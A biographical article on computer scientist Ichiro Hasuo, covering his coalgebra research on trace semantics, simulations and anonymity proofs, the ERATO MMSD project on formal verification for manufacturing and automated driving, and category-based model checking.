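# Ichiro Hasuo: career and work, from coalgebra to safety proofs for automated driving

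## Education, posts and present role

Ichiro Hasuo, born in 1978, is a Japanese computer scientist and a professor at the National Institute of Informatics (NII) in Tokyo. He started out in the abstract mathematics of computer systems and has since applied it to engineering, above all to proofs that automated vehicles drive safely. From 2016 to 2025 he directed Metamathematics for Systems Design (ERATO MMSD), a project funded through the ERATO scheme of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). He is also a founder of Imiron, a company that grew out of the work on driving.

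Most of this work belongs to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. A test checks a program's output for one input, while a proof covers every input, even when there are infinitely many. The techniques are called formal methods, and engineers already use them where failure is expensive. In *Extending Formal Methods to Manufacturing* (2017), an issue of the institute's magazine NII Today about Hasuo's project, his colleague Fuyuki Ishikawa mentions the French underground, where engineers checked the train software while writing it. He also cites FeliCa, the technology behind a Japanese mobile payment system. Its developers wrote their specification in a notation with fixed grammar and meaning, because ordinary Japanese or English could be misread. Formal methods have a reputation for being slow and expensive, and few companies use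 them outside such special cases.

Within this field, Hasuo specialises in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes structures and the relations between them at a high level of abstraction. A category theorist mostly ignores what an object is made of and studies how it maps to other objects. A theorem proved at this level of abstraction holds for everything that fits the pattern. Hasuo told the magazine that from high enough up, "software and cars, for example, start to look the same".

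He went on to say that they are not quite the same. A car is a cyber-physical system, a physical machine or process controlled by software. A program moves in separate steps, while a car moves continuously. Many questions about a program have a yes or no answer, but a car's engineers want to know how many seconds it needs to stop, how much energy it uses, or how probable a failure is. Computer scientists therefore need to extend their methods for programs before applying them to cars, and this extension became the subject of the ERATO project.

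### Education and posts

The dates in the table come from the CV on his research group's website, Group MMM (2024). The ranks match those in his entry in KAKEN, Japan's national database of research grants (*蓮尾 一郎 Hasuo Ichiro*), for the years the entry covers.

| Period | Post | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 – April 2007 | Junior researcher | Radboud University Nijmegen |
| May 2007 – March 2011 | Assistant professor | Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS), Kyoto University |
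| April 2011 – July 2015 | Lecturer | University of Tokyo |
| August 2015 – March 2017 | Associate professor | University of Tokyo |
| April 2017 – March 2022 | Associate professor | NII |
| April 2022 – present | Professor | NII |

Hasuo received his BSc in mathematics from the University of Tokyo in 2002 and his MSc in mathematical and computing sciences from the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 2004. His master's thesis, *Kripke Completeness of First-Order Constructive Logics with Strong Negation*, supervised by Ryo Kashima, was in pure logic. In a constructive logic, a statement holds only when there is a way to establish it, so "A or not A" does not hold automatically. With strong negation, denying a statement likewise requires a direct refutation. A logic is complete if its rules are sufficient to prove everything that holds in all of its models. Kripke models, named after the philosopher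 Saul Kripke, represent how knowledge can grow from one state to the next.

Hasuo changed direction after a summer school in 2003, where Dirk Pattinson's lectures introduced him to coalgebra, a mathematical description of a system by its states and what each state can do in one step. In the preface to his doctoral thesis, *Tracing Anonymity with Coalgebras* (Hasuo, 2008), he thanks Pattinson and credits Kashima, Izumi Takeuti and Hiroshi Watanabe with persuading him to go to the Netherlands, where he lived abroad for the first time.

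At Nijmegen he joined the Security of Systems group and worked under Bart Jacobs, funded by a Dutch research council project on the security and correctness of computer programs. His thesis gives April 2004 as the start of this job, a month later than his CV does. In it he developed a coalgebraic theory of how systems behave and used it to verify that network protocols keep their users anonymous. He defended the thesis on 10 March 2008 and received the doctorate cum laude. By then he had been working in Kyoto for ten months, and one of the five members of his reading committee, Masahito Hasegawa, was from Kyoto University.

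In Kyoto, Hasuo was an assistant professor at RIMS. From October 2007 until he left in March 2011, he also held a research grant from JST's PRESTO programme for a project titled *Mathematics for "Science of Computer Systems"*.

He first came to physical systems in these years, more or less by accident. Kohei Suenaga (末永), a computer scientist now at Kyoto University, tells the story in *蓮尾一郎氏の令和6年度科学技術分野の文部科学大臣表彰科学技術賞受賞に寄せて*, a tribute he wrote when Hasuo won a government prize in 2024. The two had met as doctoral students at a conference in Portugal in 2007. In 2010 Suenaga was designing a programming language with a symbol for an infinitely small number, and he asked Hasuo for advice because he thought somebody who did coalgebra ought to know about infinity. They decided that coalgebra had nothing to do with the problem, but the conversation led them both into hybrid systems, which neither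 had worked on before. These systems combine sudden switches with continuous change, as in a room whose heater is turned on and off by a thermostat.

Hasuo moved to the University of Tokyo as a lecturer in April 2011 and became associate professor there in August 2015. He was in charge of the logic course from 2011 to 2016. Suenaga recalls once offering Hasuo the sentence "either it is raining today or it is not" as something anyone would have to agree with. He later heard that Hasuo was using it in lectures to show students where classical and constructive logic differ. In classical logic the sentence is true automatically, whereas a constructive logician would first want to check whether it is raining.

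Hasuo was already moving toward engineering before ERATO MMSD, as the titles of his grants from the Tokyo years show. The one that started in 2012, *Taming New Computing Paradigms*, was about the meaning of programs, while another, which started in July 2015, was titled *Manufacturing Support by Category Theory and Mathematical Logic*. JST chose ERATO MMSD as one of three ERATO projects for 2016, out of proposals from all scientific fields. The work began that October, and six months later Hasuo left the University of Tokyo for NII.

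Hasuo told NII Today that another reason for his move towards industry went back to Nijmegen. His doctoral supervisor used to say that some theoretical research only becomes possible through practical application, and so told him to "go on site and get your hands dirty!" Hasuo still called himself a theoretical researcher and admitted that he and his fellow theorists were somewhat anxious about talking to practitioners.

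At NII he directed the Global Research Center for Systems Design and Mathematics from November 2017 to March 2022. On 1 April 2022 he became a full professor and director of the Research Center for Mathematical Trust in Software and Systems. He has also held an appointment at SOKENDAI, the Graduate University for Advanced Studies, since 2017.

### The present role

Hasuo still directs the centre in 2026. NII's *Research Centers* lists him as director and describes the aim as bringing formal methods from software engineering into manufacturing, from a product's specification through to its maintenance. Baldwin, Dengal and colleagues (2026), the five members of NII's international advisory board, also name him as its leader in *Report of the NII IAB Meeting (2026)*. They met at the institute on 2 and 3 March 2026 and found that the centre publishes steadily at the leading conferences and combines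 theory with practice well. This praise should carry limited weight, because NII convenes the board itself and its members praised every research centre they discussed. Their one reservation is more informative. They described the centre's effect on society as still to come, and as dependent on the successful transfer of its technology to companies.

As of late November 2026, Hasuo's homepage still lists him as research director of the ERATO project, which has ended. JST's *HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design* gives the project's term as October 2016 to March 2025, and the website of Hasuo's centre, the MTSS Center for short, marks the project as concluded.

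The centre's main current grant, *Network of Software Studies towards Social Trust in Information Technologies*, is from ASPIRE, a JST programme for international collaboration. It runs from February 2024 to March 2029 and joins Hasuo's group with those of three professors in Europe: Jacobs, his former supervisor, at Nijmegen; Joost-Pieter Katoen at RWTH Aachen University; and Sam Staton at Oxford. The first annual report, JST's *情報技術への社会的信頼を樹立するソフトウェア研究ネットワーク*, lists seven research goals. Some concern methods, such as how to break a safety guarantee for a whole system into contracts that each component must keep. Others concern particular kinds of system, including automated driving, machine learning and quantum computing.

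The partners have mostly done groundwork so far. In 2024 more than 30 of them spent six days at a camp with 15 sessions, where they produced a log of about 60 pages and identified over 15 topics on which they expected quick results. The report also lists two joint papers with researchers at Nijmegen, at the conferences TACAS 2024 and CAV 2024. Both are about model checking, the automatic examination of everything a model of a system can do, and use ideas from category theory to check a large model piece by piece. The TACAS paper came out so soon after the grant started that work on it must have begun earlier, which is unsurprising because Hasuo had kept publishing with Jacobs long after he left the Netherlands.

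Outside NII, his most prominent current duty is for ICALP, the main annual conference of the European Association for Theoretical Computer Science. According to the organisers' call for papers on Logic List, he and Manuel Bodirsky of TU Dresden are co-chairs of Track B for the 2027 meeting, in Kraków from 5 to 9 July. Track B covers automata, logic, semantics and the theory of programming. The co-chairs lead the committee that selects the papers, for the first time in two rounds. The first round closed on 15 September 2026, and authors are due to hear the outcome on 8 December.

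His talks in 2026 roughly reflect how he divides his time. At CONFEST 2026, a joint meeting of several conferences on concurrency and verification, he gave a keynote on category theory for fast model checking algorithms. His keynote at FM 2026, a conference on formal methods, was about finding problems for formal methods in what he calls the jungle of automated driving. He is also Chief Scientific Officer of Imiron alongside his professorship, according to his CONFEST 2026 speaker biography, *Ichiro Hasuo*.

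### Honours

Hasuo won his first major prize in 2012, when he was a lecturer in Tokyo. The internet entrepreneur Hiroshi Fujiwara had just founded an award for mathematics with applications useful to society, with the support of the Mathematical Society of Japan. Toshiyuki Katsura (桂), who chaired the jury, describes the first ceremony, held on 30 September 2012, in *藤原洋数理科学賞授賞式*. Masanao Ozawa of Nagoya University won the main prize for his work on the foundations of quantum information theory, and Hasuo and Yasuaki Hiraoka of Kyushu University each received an encouragement prize. The jury honoured Hasuo for the formal verification of computer systems using categorical algebra and coalgebra, so it saw practical value in his abstract work four years before ERATO MMSD began.

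Five conferences have since given best or distinguished paper awards to papers of which he is an author.

| Year | Conference | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | CONCUR (concurrency theory) | Natsuki Urabe |
| 2018 | ICECCS (engineering of complex computer systems) | Étienne André, Masaki Waga |
| 2023 | CAV (computer-aided verification) | Mayuko Kori, Flavio Ascari, Filippo Bonchi, Roberto Bruni, Roberta Gori |
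| 2024 | ICTAC (theoretical aspects of computing) | Kittiphon Phalakarn, Sasinee Pruekprasert |
| 2025 | ATVA (automated verification and analysis) | Hiroya Fujinami, Masaki Waga, Jie An, Kohei Suenaga, Nayuta Yanagisawa, Hiroki Iseri |

The two most recent papers lean towards engineering in their aims. The ICTAC paper treats control as a game that a controller plays against its surroundings and against chance. It looks for a template that many winning strategies fit, rather than a single winning strategy, so that the controller has some freedom when conditions change. *Componentwise Automata Learning for System Integration*, listed in the ATVA 2025 programme, applies automata learning to one component at a time. Automata learning means working out a model of a system from how it responds to inputs.

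In April 2024 Hasuo, Ishikawa and Shin-ya Katsumata jointly received the education ministry's Commendation for Science and Technology, in the research category, for mathematical research on software that supports public trust in future information technology. All three had led groups in the ERATO project. Katsumata's group worked on abstract theory, Hasuo's extended formal methods to physical systems, and Ishikawa's combined formal methods with artificial intelligence and software engineering.

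## Coalgebra research in Nijmegen, Kyoto and Tokyo

Hasuo begins his doctoral thesis, *Tracing Anonymity with Coalgebras*, by remarking that computer systems rarely behave as people expect, even though people made them. He infers that people do not quite understand these systems yet and need a mathematical theory of them. He chose coalgebra as the basis because it covers many kinds of system with fairly simple mathematics.

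### A system as a map from X to FX

A coalgebra is a map from X to FX, where X is the set of states a system can be in and F specifies what one step can produce. Suppose a machine outputs one letter at each step and moves to a next state. FX is then the set of all pairs of a letter and a state. If the map takes the state x to the pair (a, x′), the machine in state x outputs a and moves to x′. For a machine with several possible moves, F changes so that FX consists of finite sets of such pairs, and the map takes each state to the set of moves possible from it.

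The advantage is that one definition of behaviour works for a wide range of recipes. An outside observer of the letter machine sees an endless string of letters and no states. These strings form a coalgebra too, since any string splits into its first letter and the string that remains. Every letter machine has exactly one map into this coalgebra that respects the steps, and it takes each state to the string that the machine outputs from that state. Category theorists call a coalgebra final if every coalgebra of the same kind has exactly one such map into it. Coinduction means using this unique map to define how a system behaves, or to prove that two systems behave alike.

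When machines can make choices, it is less obvious what it means for two of them to be alike. Hasuo illustrates this with two machines that both accept only the words ab and ac. The first outputs a and then chooses between b and c. The second chooses at the start, between an a-move to a state where only b is possible and an a-move to a state where only c is possible. Coinduction with ordinary sets and functions distinguishes the two machines, because only the first can still choose between b and c after a.

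For many purposes this distinction is too fine. An engineer who wants to know whether a system can ever produce a certain unwanted sequence does not need to know when the choice leading to it occurs. Trace semantics records only the possible runs, so it treats the two machines as equal. Hasuo wanted to obtain trace semantics from coinduction as well.

### Trace semantics in a Kleisli category

He did so by moving the same diagrams to a different category. In a Kleisli category, an arrow from X to Y takes each element of X to a branching of elements of Y. For a non-deterministic system, which has several possible moves without probabilities, the branching is a set. For a probabilistic system, it is a distribution. Composing two arrows flattens two rounds of branching into one. If the first round leads to z with probability 2/3 and to a coin toss between x and y with probability 1/3, the composite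 assigns probability 2/3 to z and 1/6 to each of x and y, without recording the order of the choices.

Other researchers had already used this idea for non-deterministic systems. Hasuo developed the general version with his supervisor, Bart Jacobs, and with Ana Sokolova, whose 2005 Eindhoven thesis was on the coalgebra of probabilistic systems. Their theory has two parameters, T for the type of branching and F for what happens in a step. Their main theorem identifies the final coalgebra in the Kleisli category, under conditions that hold for both non-deterministic and probabilistic branching. For machines that can output a letter or stop, this coalgebra consists of the finite words, whereas the final coalgebra for the same machines in the category of sets also contains the infinite words.

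One of the thesis's examples is a probabilistic machine with three states.

- In x, the machine stops with probability 1/3, outputs a and moves to y with probability 1/3, and outputs a and moves to z with probability 1/3.
- In y, it stops with probability 1/2, and otherwise outputs a and stays in y.
- In z, it outputs a forever.

Starting from x, the machine stops at once with probability 1/3. To output exactly n letters and then stop, for n ≥ 1, it has to move to y, stay there n − 1 times and then stop, which has probability (1/3)(1/2)ⁿ. These probabilities add up to 1/3 over all n ≥ 1, so the machine stops with total probability 2/3. With the remaining probability 1/3, it enters z and never stops. Hasuo therefore lets T stand for distributions whose probabilities may add up to less than 1.

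The missing third is a limitation. A system designed never to stop, as many controllers are, has no finite traces for this theory to compare. The thesis also covers infinite runs, but only for non-deterministic systems.

### Forward and backward simulations

Trace semantics is useful for comparing a specification, which is simple and known to be safe, with a more complicated implementation. If every run of the implementation is also a run of the specification, the implementation is safe too. There are usually infinitely many runs, so nobody can check them one at a time. A simulation compares single steps instead of whole runs.

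A forward simulation pairs states of the implementation with states of the specification. If the implementation outputs a and moves to a new state, the specification must be able to output a from the paired state and reach a state paired with the implementation's new one. A backward simulation starts from the end of a step. If the implementation has moved from one state to another by outputting a, every specification state paired with the later state must be reachable, by outputting a, from a specification state paired with the earlier one.

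The machines for ab and ac show why it helps to have both forward and backward simulations. If the machine that chooses late is the implementation and the one that chooses early is the specification, no forward simulation exists, because the early machine fixes its second letter when it outputs a, and the late machine can then output the other letter. There is a backward simulation, which pairs the late machine's middle state with both middle states of the early one. Whichever letter comes last, one of those two states could have led to it.

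Nancy Lynch and Frits Vaandrager had studied these techniques systematically for non-deterministic systems in 1995. *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations*, a 2006 paper that Hasuo wrote in Nijmegen and that became a chapter of the thesis, gave a version that also covers probabilistic systems. A map between coalgebras normally has to satisfy an equation. Hasuo replaced the equality with an inequality, which gives forward simulations in one direction and backward simulations in the other. He then proved the soundness theorem for all these systems at once. If there is a simulation of either kind, the first system has no runs that the second lacks, and in the probabilistic case, no run is more probable in the first than in the second.

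The converse of the theorem is false, because all of one system's runs can be runs of the other even when there is no forward or backward simulation between them. Hasuo showed that a combination of the two kinds of simulation, through a third system, always exists in such cases, but one then has to find that system too.

### From possible to probable: proofs of anonymity

In the thesis, Hasuo tests the theory on network protocols meant to hide who did something. He did this work with Yoshinobu Kawabe and Hideki Sakurada during two stays at the research laboratories of the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, in autumn 2006 and April 2007. Kawabe, Sakurada and colleagues already had a proof method for non-deterministic protocols, and the aim was to extend it to probabilistic ones.

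In *Probabilistic Anonymity via Coalgebraic Simulations*, the first paper on this, Hasuo and Kawabe use a well-known puzzle to explain why probability is important. Three cryptographers have dinner, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency pays. They want to reveal whether one of them is paying, but not which one. Each flips a coin that she and one neighbour can see, so everybody sees two coins. Each then announces whether the two coins she sees agree, but the payer, if there is one, lies. An odd number of "disagree" answers means one of them is paying.

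A non-deterministic analysis covers only which announcements are possible. Any announcement with an odd number of disagreements is possible whoever paid, so the protocol passes even if the coins are unfair. But suppose that each coin lands heads nine times out of ten. All three coins then match with probability 0.73, in which case only the payer says "disagree". Each of the other three announcements with an odd number of disagreements has a probability of 0.09. If all three cryptographers were equally likely to pay, an outsider who hears a single "disagree" can be about 80% sure that the person who said it paid.

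Mohit Bhargava and Catuscia Palamidessi had already proposed a definition of anonymity that excludes this: each announcement must be equally probable whoever pays. What was missing was a general way of proving that a protocol meets it. Kawabe's method for the non-deterministic case has three steps:

1. Model the protocol as an automaton.
2. Build an anonymised copy, in which any user could have performed the act that one user performed in the original.
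3. Prove that the two have the same traces. The copy has all the original's traces by construction, and a simulation shows that it has no others.

The third step was the main obstacle, because it was far from clear what a probabilistic simulation should be. In the coalgebraic theory, Hasuo and Kawabe only had to change T from sets to distributions. The general definition then produced a probabilistic one, in which a table of numbers replaces the pairing of states, and the soundness theorem already applied to it. They still had to work out the rest of the method. In the anonymised copy, for instance, they had to divide the blame among the users in proportion to how suspicious each was beforehand.

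The longer journal version, *Probabilistic Anonymity via Coalgebraic Simulations* (Hasuo, Kawabe and Sakurada, 2010), also treats Crowds, a protocol for anonymous web browsing. A user's request passes through randomly chosen relays before it reaches the website. If some relays are corrupt, whoever hands them a request looks more suspicious than the other users, so Crowds fails the strict definition of anonymity. It can still satisfy a weaker one called probable innocence. If all users were equally suspicious at first, probable innocence means that an observer never becomes more than 50% confident that a particular user made the request.

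The theory did not cover systems that combine non-determinism and probability. This is a serious gap for security, where one would like to model the protocol's own random choices with probabilities and leave the attacker's choices open. Hasuo writes in the thesis that he could not find a suitable T for the combination, which he calls notoriously difficult.

### Concurrency and the microcosm principle

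The last chapter of the thesis, again joint work with Jacobs and Sokolova, is about systems that run in parallel. Engineers would like to work out the behaviour of the combined system from the behaviours of its parts, so that they can verify each part separately. When the three tried to write this as an equation, they noticed that "in parallel" meant combining two systems on one side and combining two behaviours on the other. A behaviour is an element of the final coalgebra, which is itself one of the systems, so the same operation occurs both among the systems and inside one of them. The mathematicians John Baez and James Dolan had named this sort of nesting the microcosm principle. Hasuo, Jacobs and Sokolova gave it a precise general form and derived conditions under which the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviours of the parts.

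### Kyoto and Tokyo: simulations that a computer can find

Hasuo continued the work on simulations in Kyoto. In *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations II* (2010), he studied a notion of probabilistic simulation that Bengt Jonsson and Kim Larsen had introduced independently of coalgebra. He showed that it almost coincides with an earlier coalgebraic definition by Jesse Hughes and Jacobs, which is a special case of his own. Jonsson and Larsen's simulation is therefore also sound.

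By then he regarded this kind of transfer as a method in its own right. In *Introduction*, a summary of his research from around 2012, he describes taking an existing technique, stating it abstractly and applying it in a new field. He expected this "lifting" to work particularly well for quantum computing and hybrid systems, and he later used the same approach in manufacturing.

A soundness theorem does not help anyone find a simulation. Hasuo took up this problem in Tokyo with Natsuki Urabe, a student in his group, in *Generic Forward and Backward Simulations III*, which won the award at CONCUR 2014. They consider automata whose moves carry weights, such as probabilities or costs, and write each automaton as a set of matrices. The row α holds the weights for starting in each state, the matrix M(a) holds the weights of the moves that output a, and the column β holds the weights for stopping.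 The weight of the word ab is then the product α·M(a)·M(b)·β.

A simulation also becomes a matrix, W. If the second automaton has α′, M′ and β′, then W is a backward simulation when it satisfies three inequalities: α·W ≤ α′, M(a)·W ≤ W·M′(a) for every letter a, and β ≤ W·β′. Soundness is now easy to see, because the inequalities let W travel through the product from right to left:

α·M(a)·M(b)·β ≤ α·M(a)·M(b)·W·β′ ≤ α·M(a)·W·M′(b)·β′ ≤ α·W·M′(a)·M′(b)·β′ ≤ α′·M′(a)·M′(b)·β′

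As an example, the three-state machine from the thesis can be compared with a one-state machine that starts with probability 2/3 and then, at each step, either stops or outputs another a, with probability 1/2 each. W has one entry for each of the states x, y and z, and the only solution is 2/3, 1 and 0, which are the probabilities that the three-state machine ever stops from those states. No forward matrix exists for this pair.

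For probabilities, the inequalities are linear, so ordinary linear programming software can solve them, which was the paper's main contribution. The method remains incomplete, because no algorithm can decide in general whether one probabilistic automaton's word probabilities all stay below another's. When the software finds no matrix, Urabe and Hasuo replace some states with descriptions of their next or previous step and search again, since this change sometimes makes a simulation possible.

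They tried this on Crowds, using the 2010 method to express probable innocence as a comparison of two automata. The table gives the search times in seconds.

| Relays | Corrupt relays | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 52.48 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 2 | 802.47 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 6 | over an hour | 1.32 |
| 30 | 6 | crashed | 11.84 |

A known formula already guaranteed probable innocence in all five cases, so this was a test of the software and produced no new results about Crowds. It does show how much the direction of the search can matter.

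Memory was the bigger problem. The backward search with 30 relays needed about 6 gigabytes. On another benchmark, the grades protocol, the software needed more than 12 gigabytes for automata with at most about 2,000 states. Specialised algorithms could handle much larger versions of that protocol, and Urabe and Hasuo call their results there "far from impressive". They point out that those algorithms only check whether two automata are equal, which is much easier. For automata weighted with costs or profits, they found no suitable benchmark, so they used randomly generated examples.

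The 2014 method did not cover runs that never end. Urabe's master's presentation of February 2016, *クライスリ模倣の無限トレースへの拡張* (Urabe, 2016), extended the soundness result to infinite traces and applied it to probabilistic automata that work on trees instead of words. *Quantitative Simulations by Matrices* (Urabe and Hasuo, 2018), the journal version of the CONCUR paper, also extends the matrix method to trees. The coalgebraic theory made the definition straightforward, but the inequalities for trees are not linear, so the step that made the search practical for words cannot be used.

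## The ERATO project, 2016–2025

Hasuo first tried the idea behind ERATO MMSD on a smaller scale. In July 2015, while he was at the University of Tokyo, he and Kohei Suenaga started a project to apply software science to industrial products, with a grant of about 18 million yen. In their closing summary, in KAKEN's *Supporting Manufacturing by Category Theory and Mathematical Logic*, they report almost forty refereed papers and joint work with about a dozen companies. The grant ran until March 2020, mostly in parallel with ERATO MMSD, so it is hard to tell which of these results came from it alone.

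In his 2017 interview with NII Today, Hasuo explained why he thought the idea would work on a larger scale. A car contains many computers, each running software, so he proposed to treat it as one large piece of software, with extensions for its physical side. He chose manufacturing partly because the Japanese economy depends on it. His interviewer, Nobuyuki Yajima, asked why he did not take existing formal methods to the factories and leave out category theory. Hasuo answered that every company needs something different, and that someone who understands a method in general terms can adapt it more easily. For example, if engineers wanted to cut a software test from a day to half a day, his team would look for an idea from formal methods that shortened that test. He promised at least five concrete improvements of this kind by March 2022, when the project was originally due to end.

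### Metatheoretical transfer

Other researchers had extended formal methods to physical systems, but usually one method and one concern at a time. Hasuo wanted a general recipe for such extensions. Let T be a method developed for software, e a new concern such as time, probability or continuous motion, and T[e] the extended method. Metatheoretical transfer means studying the step from T and e to T[e] as a mathematical object. A theorem about this step applies to many methods or concerns at once, and one proof of correctness covers every method the recipe produces. The name alludes to metamathematics, which studies mathematical activities such as writing proofs.

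Coalgebra is one example, with automata theory as T and the choice of F bringing in the new concern. Another grew out of the programming language that Suenaga was designing in 2010, with its symbol for an infinitely small number. Here e is always continuous change, while T can be any verification method that fits into first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". The recipe adds a single constant, dt, for an infinitely small positive number. A short program can then describe continuous motion:

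t := 0; while t ≤ 1 do t := t + dt

Each pass through the loop raises t by an infinitely small amount, so t climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. The loop runs 1 + 1/dt times, which is infinitely many, and t ends at 1 + dt. No computer could run this program, but one can still prove facts about it, such as that t never exceeds 1.001. A pass starts only if t is at most 1, so afterwards t is at most 1 + dt, and dt is smaller than 0.001. The same argument would work for an ordinary loop with a step of 0.0001.

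Showing that such arguments are valid is hard because the real numbers contain no infinitely small positive number. Suenaga and Hasuo used nonstandard analysis, in which the logician Abraham Robinson had constructed a larger number system that does contain such numbers. Robinson's transfer principle guarantees that a first-order statement holds in the larger system exactly when it holds for the real numbers. Suenaga and Hasuo extended the principle to the logic of programs, so the usual rules for reasoning about loops also apply to loops with dt.

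The early website of ERATO MMSD lists four papers on this approach, published between 2011 and 2016. The project was therefore showcasing an approach that predated it, and it was still unclear whether the approach would produce anything a manufacturer could use.

### The groups

The project had four groups.

| Group | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Metatheoretical Integration | Shin-ya Katsumata, NII | Find the general theory behind the extensions |
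| 1: Heterogeneous Formal Methods | Ichiro Hasuo, NII | Extend particular methods to physical systems |
| 2: Formal Methods in Industry | Krzysztof Czarnecki, University of Waterloo, Canada | Try the methods out, above all on automated driving |
| 3: Formal Methods and Intelligence | Fuyuki Ishikawa, NII | Combine the methods with machine learning and engineers' know-how |

The project had other sites in Japan. Suenaga led one at Kyoto University, and Masahito Hasegawa, who had been on Hasuo's doctoral committee, led another at RIMS. Hayato Waki led the optimisation work at Kyushu University, and Toshimitsu Ushio led the control theory work at Osaka University. By September 2019 the project had 28 researchers and more than 20 students, according to Hasuo's slides for the talk *Formal Methods for Cyber-Physical Systems, at Work*. It had received more than 150 applications.

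Ushio approached the problem from the opposite side to Hasuo, starting, as control engineers do, with continuous motion and adding discrete decisions to it. When a robot carries objects, for instance, logic can describe the steps of the job, while control theory finds the path that uses the least energy. Ushio was also much more cautious about timing. He told NII Today that the basic theories would take 10 or 20 years to reach applications, and that he would be happy if the project produced a single solution for making new technology both safe and reassuring. Ishikawa had more immediate questions, such as whether a product that has always had 30 kinds of test could manage with 25, or whether it needs 40.

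The Waterloo team was building an automated driving system, Autonomoose, from scratch, and the project used it as a testbed. Katsumata's group followed the work of the other groups and looked for common mathematical structure, as "mathematicians who are good listeners". In one result, which came out of a reading group on deep learning, David Sprunger and Katsumata described the algorithm for training recurrent neural networks in terms of traced monoidal categories, which mathematicians also use to study knots and recursive programs.

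### Working without a complete model

Proving that a system is safe requires a white-box model, a complete description of how the system works inside, but many physical products have no such model. According to JST's first mid-term evaluation, *ERATO 蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価概要書*, the project responded by adding research on systems whose governing rules are not fully known, combining logical with statistical reasoning, and making automated driving its main target.

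Automated driving had been part of the project's plan from the beginning, and by 2017 Hasuo already expected to do more testing than proving. One reason was that no algorithm can decide, for every system that combines discrete switching with continuous change, whether the system can reach a given state. He also thought that companies would benefit more from finding a bug, which an engineer can start fixing at once, than from a proof, which is convincing only to someone who understands its assumptions.

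By 2019 Hasuo was calling for formal methods that are "down-scalable". With traditional methods, a company has to pay for a complete model before it gets any benefit. This can be worthwhile for aircraft or spacecraft, where failure is extremely expensive. For the car industry, he wanted methods that would give about half the assurance for half the cost.

Search-based testing is one such method. A program treats the system as a black box, feeds it an input such as a pattern of throttle and brake, and observes what happens. A pass or fail result doesn't show which input to try next, so the program scores how close each run came to failure, an idea that Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published in 2009. If a car must stay below 120 km/h, a run that peaks at 115 is closer to failure than one that peaks at 90, so the program next tries inputs similar to those of the faster run. Zhenya Zhang,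 Hasuo and colleagues added an upper layer that chooses which region of inputs to search. These methods find bugs, but finding none does not prove that the system is safe.

A second line of work was monitoring, which means finding every stretch of a recorded log that matches a pattern. Masaki Waga, Hasuo and Suenaga developed a tool for this called MONAA. In Hasuo's example, the pattern is frequent gear changes within three seconds of shifting up to fourth, and a match might run from 18.9 to 23.2 seconds. Because time is continuous, a match that can start at 18.9 seconds can perhaps also start at 18.91 or 18.901, so there may be infinitely many matches. MONAA uses inequalities on the start and end times to describe whole families of matches at once.

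It processes about a million events per second on a laptop, and the team also implemented the algorithm on the RH850, a car chip from the Japanese manufacturer Renesas. A related tool accepts patterns with an unknown number, such as "no c for p seconds after b", and finds the values of p that fit the log. This tool is about a hundred times slower, but it helps engineers in industry, who often find it hard to fix an exact specification in advance.

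### The promise of five improvements

The best-documented industrial result is a program that searches for gas turbine control designs meeting several requirements at once. Sota Sato, Hasuo and colleagues worked on it with Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. According to the 2021 announcement on the ERATO MMSD website, earlier automatic methods could not match the designs of human experts, while the new program found controllers of comparable quality. The team applied it to the design process of commercial products. The first mid-term panel also singled out a tool for arguing that automated driving is safe, which the project had developed with a Japanese car maker.

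These are two clear cases, and Hasuo had promised five. There may well be others, since the project worked with many companies and some of the work was confidential. But neither of JST's mid-term panels counted the improvements or reported how much time or money any company had saved. On this evidence, Hasuo only partly fulfilled his promise.

### JST's two evaluations

The same five-person panel, chaired by Hideyuki Tokuda, evaluated the project twice. In the first evaluation, from around 2020, the panel counted 48 papers at top-ranked international conferences, four best paper awards and five patent applications. It wrote the second, JST's *ERATO蓮尾メタ数理システムデザインプロジェクト中間評価②概要書*, during the extension that began in April 2022. By then the project had published 325 papers, 108 of them at conferences in roughly the top 16% of the field, and had filed 16 patent applications. The panel graded the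 project A+, which it explained as "sufficient results".

It praised GA-RSS most, the project's method for proving that driving manoeuvres are safe. It also noted that the collaboration with Waterloo had shrunk because the Canadian team had moved on to the safety of AI-based perception. For the remaining time, it hoped for a consortium of companies and a clearer presentation of the results to the public.

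In the first evaluation the panel had made the more fundamental complaint that it was hard to see which results used the "metamathematics" in the project's name. Yajima had teased Hasuo about the name in 2017, and Hasuo had promised to think of something catchier by 2022. The panel had a point, because MONAA and search-based testing rely on logic and automata theory, and both can be explained without mentioning metatheoretical transfer. Hasuo argued in his 2019 talk that the mathematicians also helped indirectly, as interpreters between disciplines, which may be true but is hard for an outsider to check.

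In the second evaluation, the panel reported that the project had developed a model-checking algorithm based on category theory that ran 6,000 times faster than existing methods. The researchers had also cut the amount of code to about a sixth by using the programming language Haskell.

### Category-based model checking

Much of this work starts from property directed reachability (PDR), an algorithm that Aaron Bradley published in 2011 for checking whether a system can ever reach an unsafe state. Suppose a system has seven states, numbered 0 to 6. It starts in 0, and only 6 is unsafe. A forward search finds that the system can reach 1 and 2, then 3, then 4, and then finds no new states. A backward search starts with the safe states, 0 to 5, and removes any state that can move outside the set. It removes 5, which can move to 6, and then stops. Both searches end with the states 0 to 4, so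 the system is safe.

Real systems have too many states for this, so PDR works with rough estimates. It tries to prove that the system is safe while also searching for a path to an unsafe state, and uses each attempt to correct the other.

In *The Lattice-Theoretic Essence of Property Directed Reachability Analysis*, Kori, Urabe and colleagues (2022) noticed that this reasoning works in any complete lattice, an ordered structure in which every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. One can therefore extend PDR (T in the 2017 notation) with probability (e) by replacing each set of states with a table that gives every state a probability. The algorithm can then check whether the risk of reaching an unsafe state stays below a given limit in a Markov decision process, which combines probabilities with free choices.

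Katsumata, Suenaga and Hasuo were among the paper's authors, and it is a good example of what the project set out to do. The general program takes about 50 lines of Haskell, and each of the two versions for probabilistic systems needs about 80 more. One of these versions was a new algorithm for systems that accumulate rewards. Category theory explains how to derive the versions and why some others are unlikely to exist, although, according to the paper, nobody needs category theory to use the algorithm.

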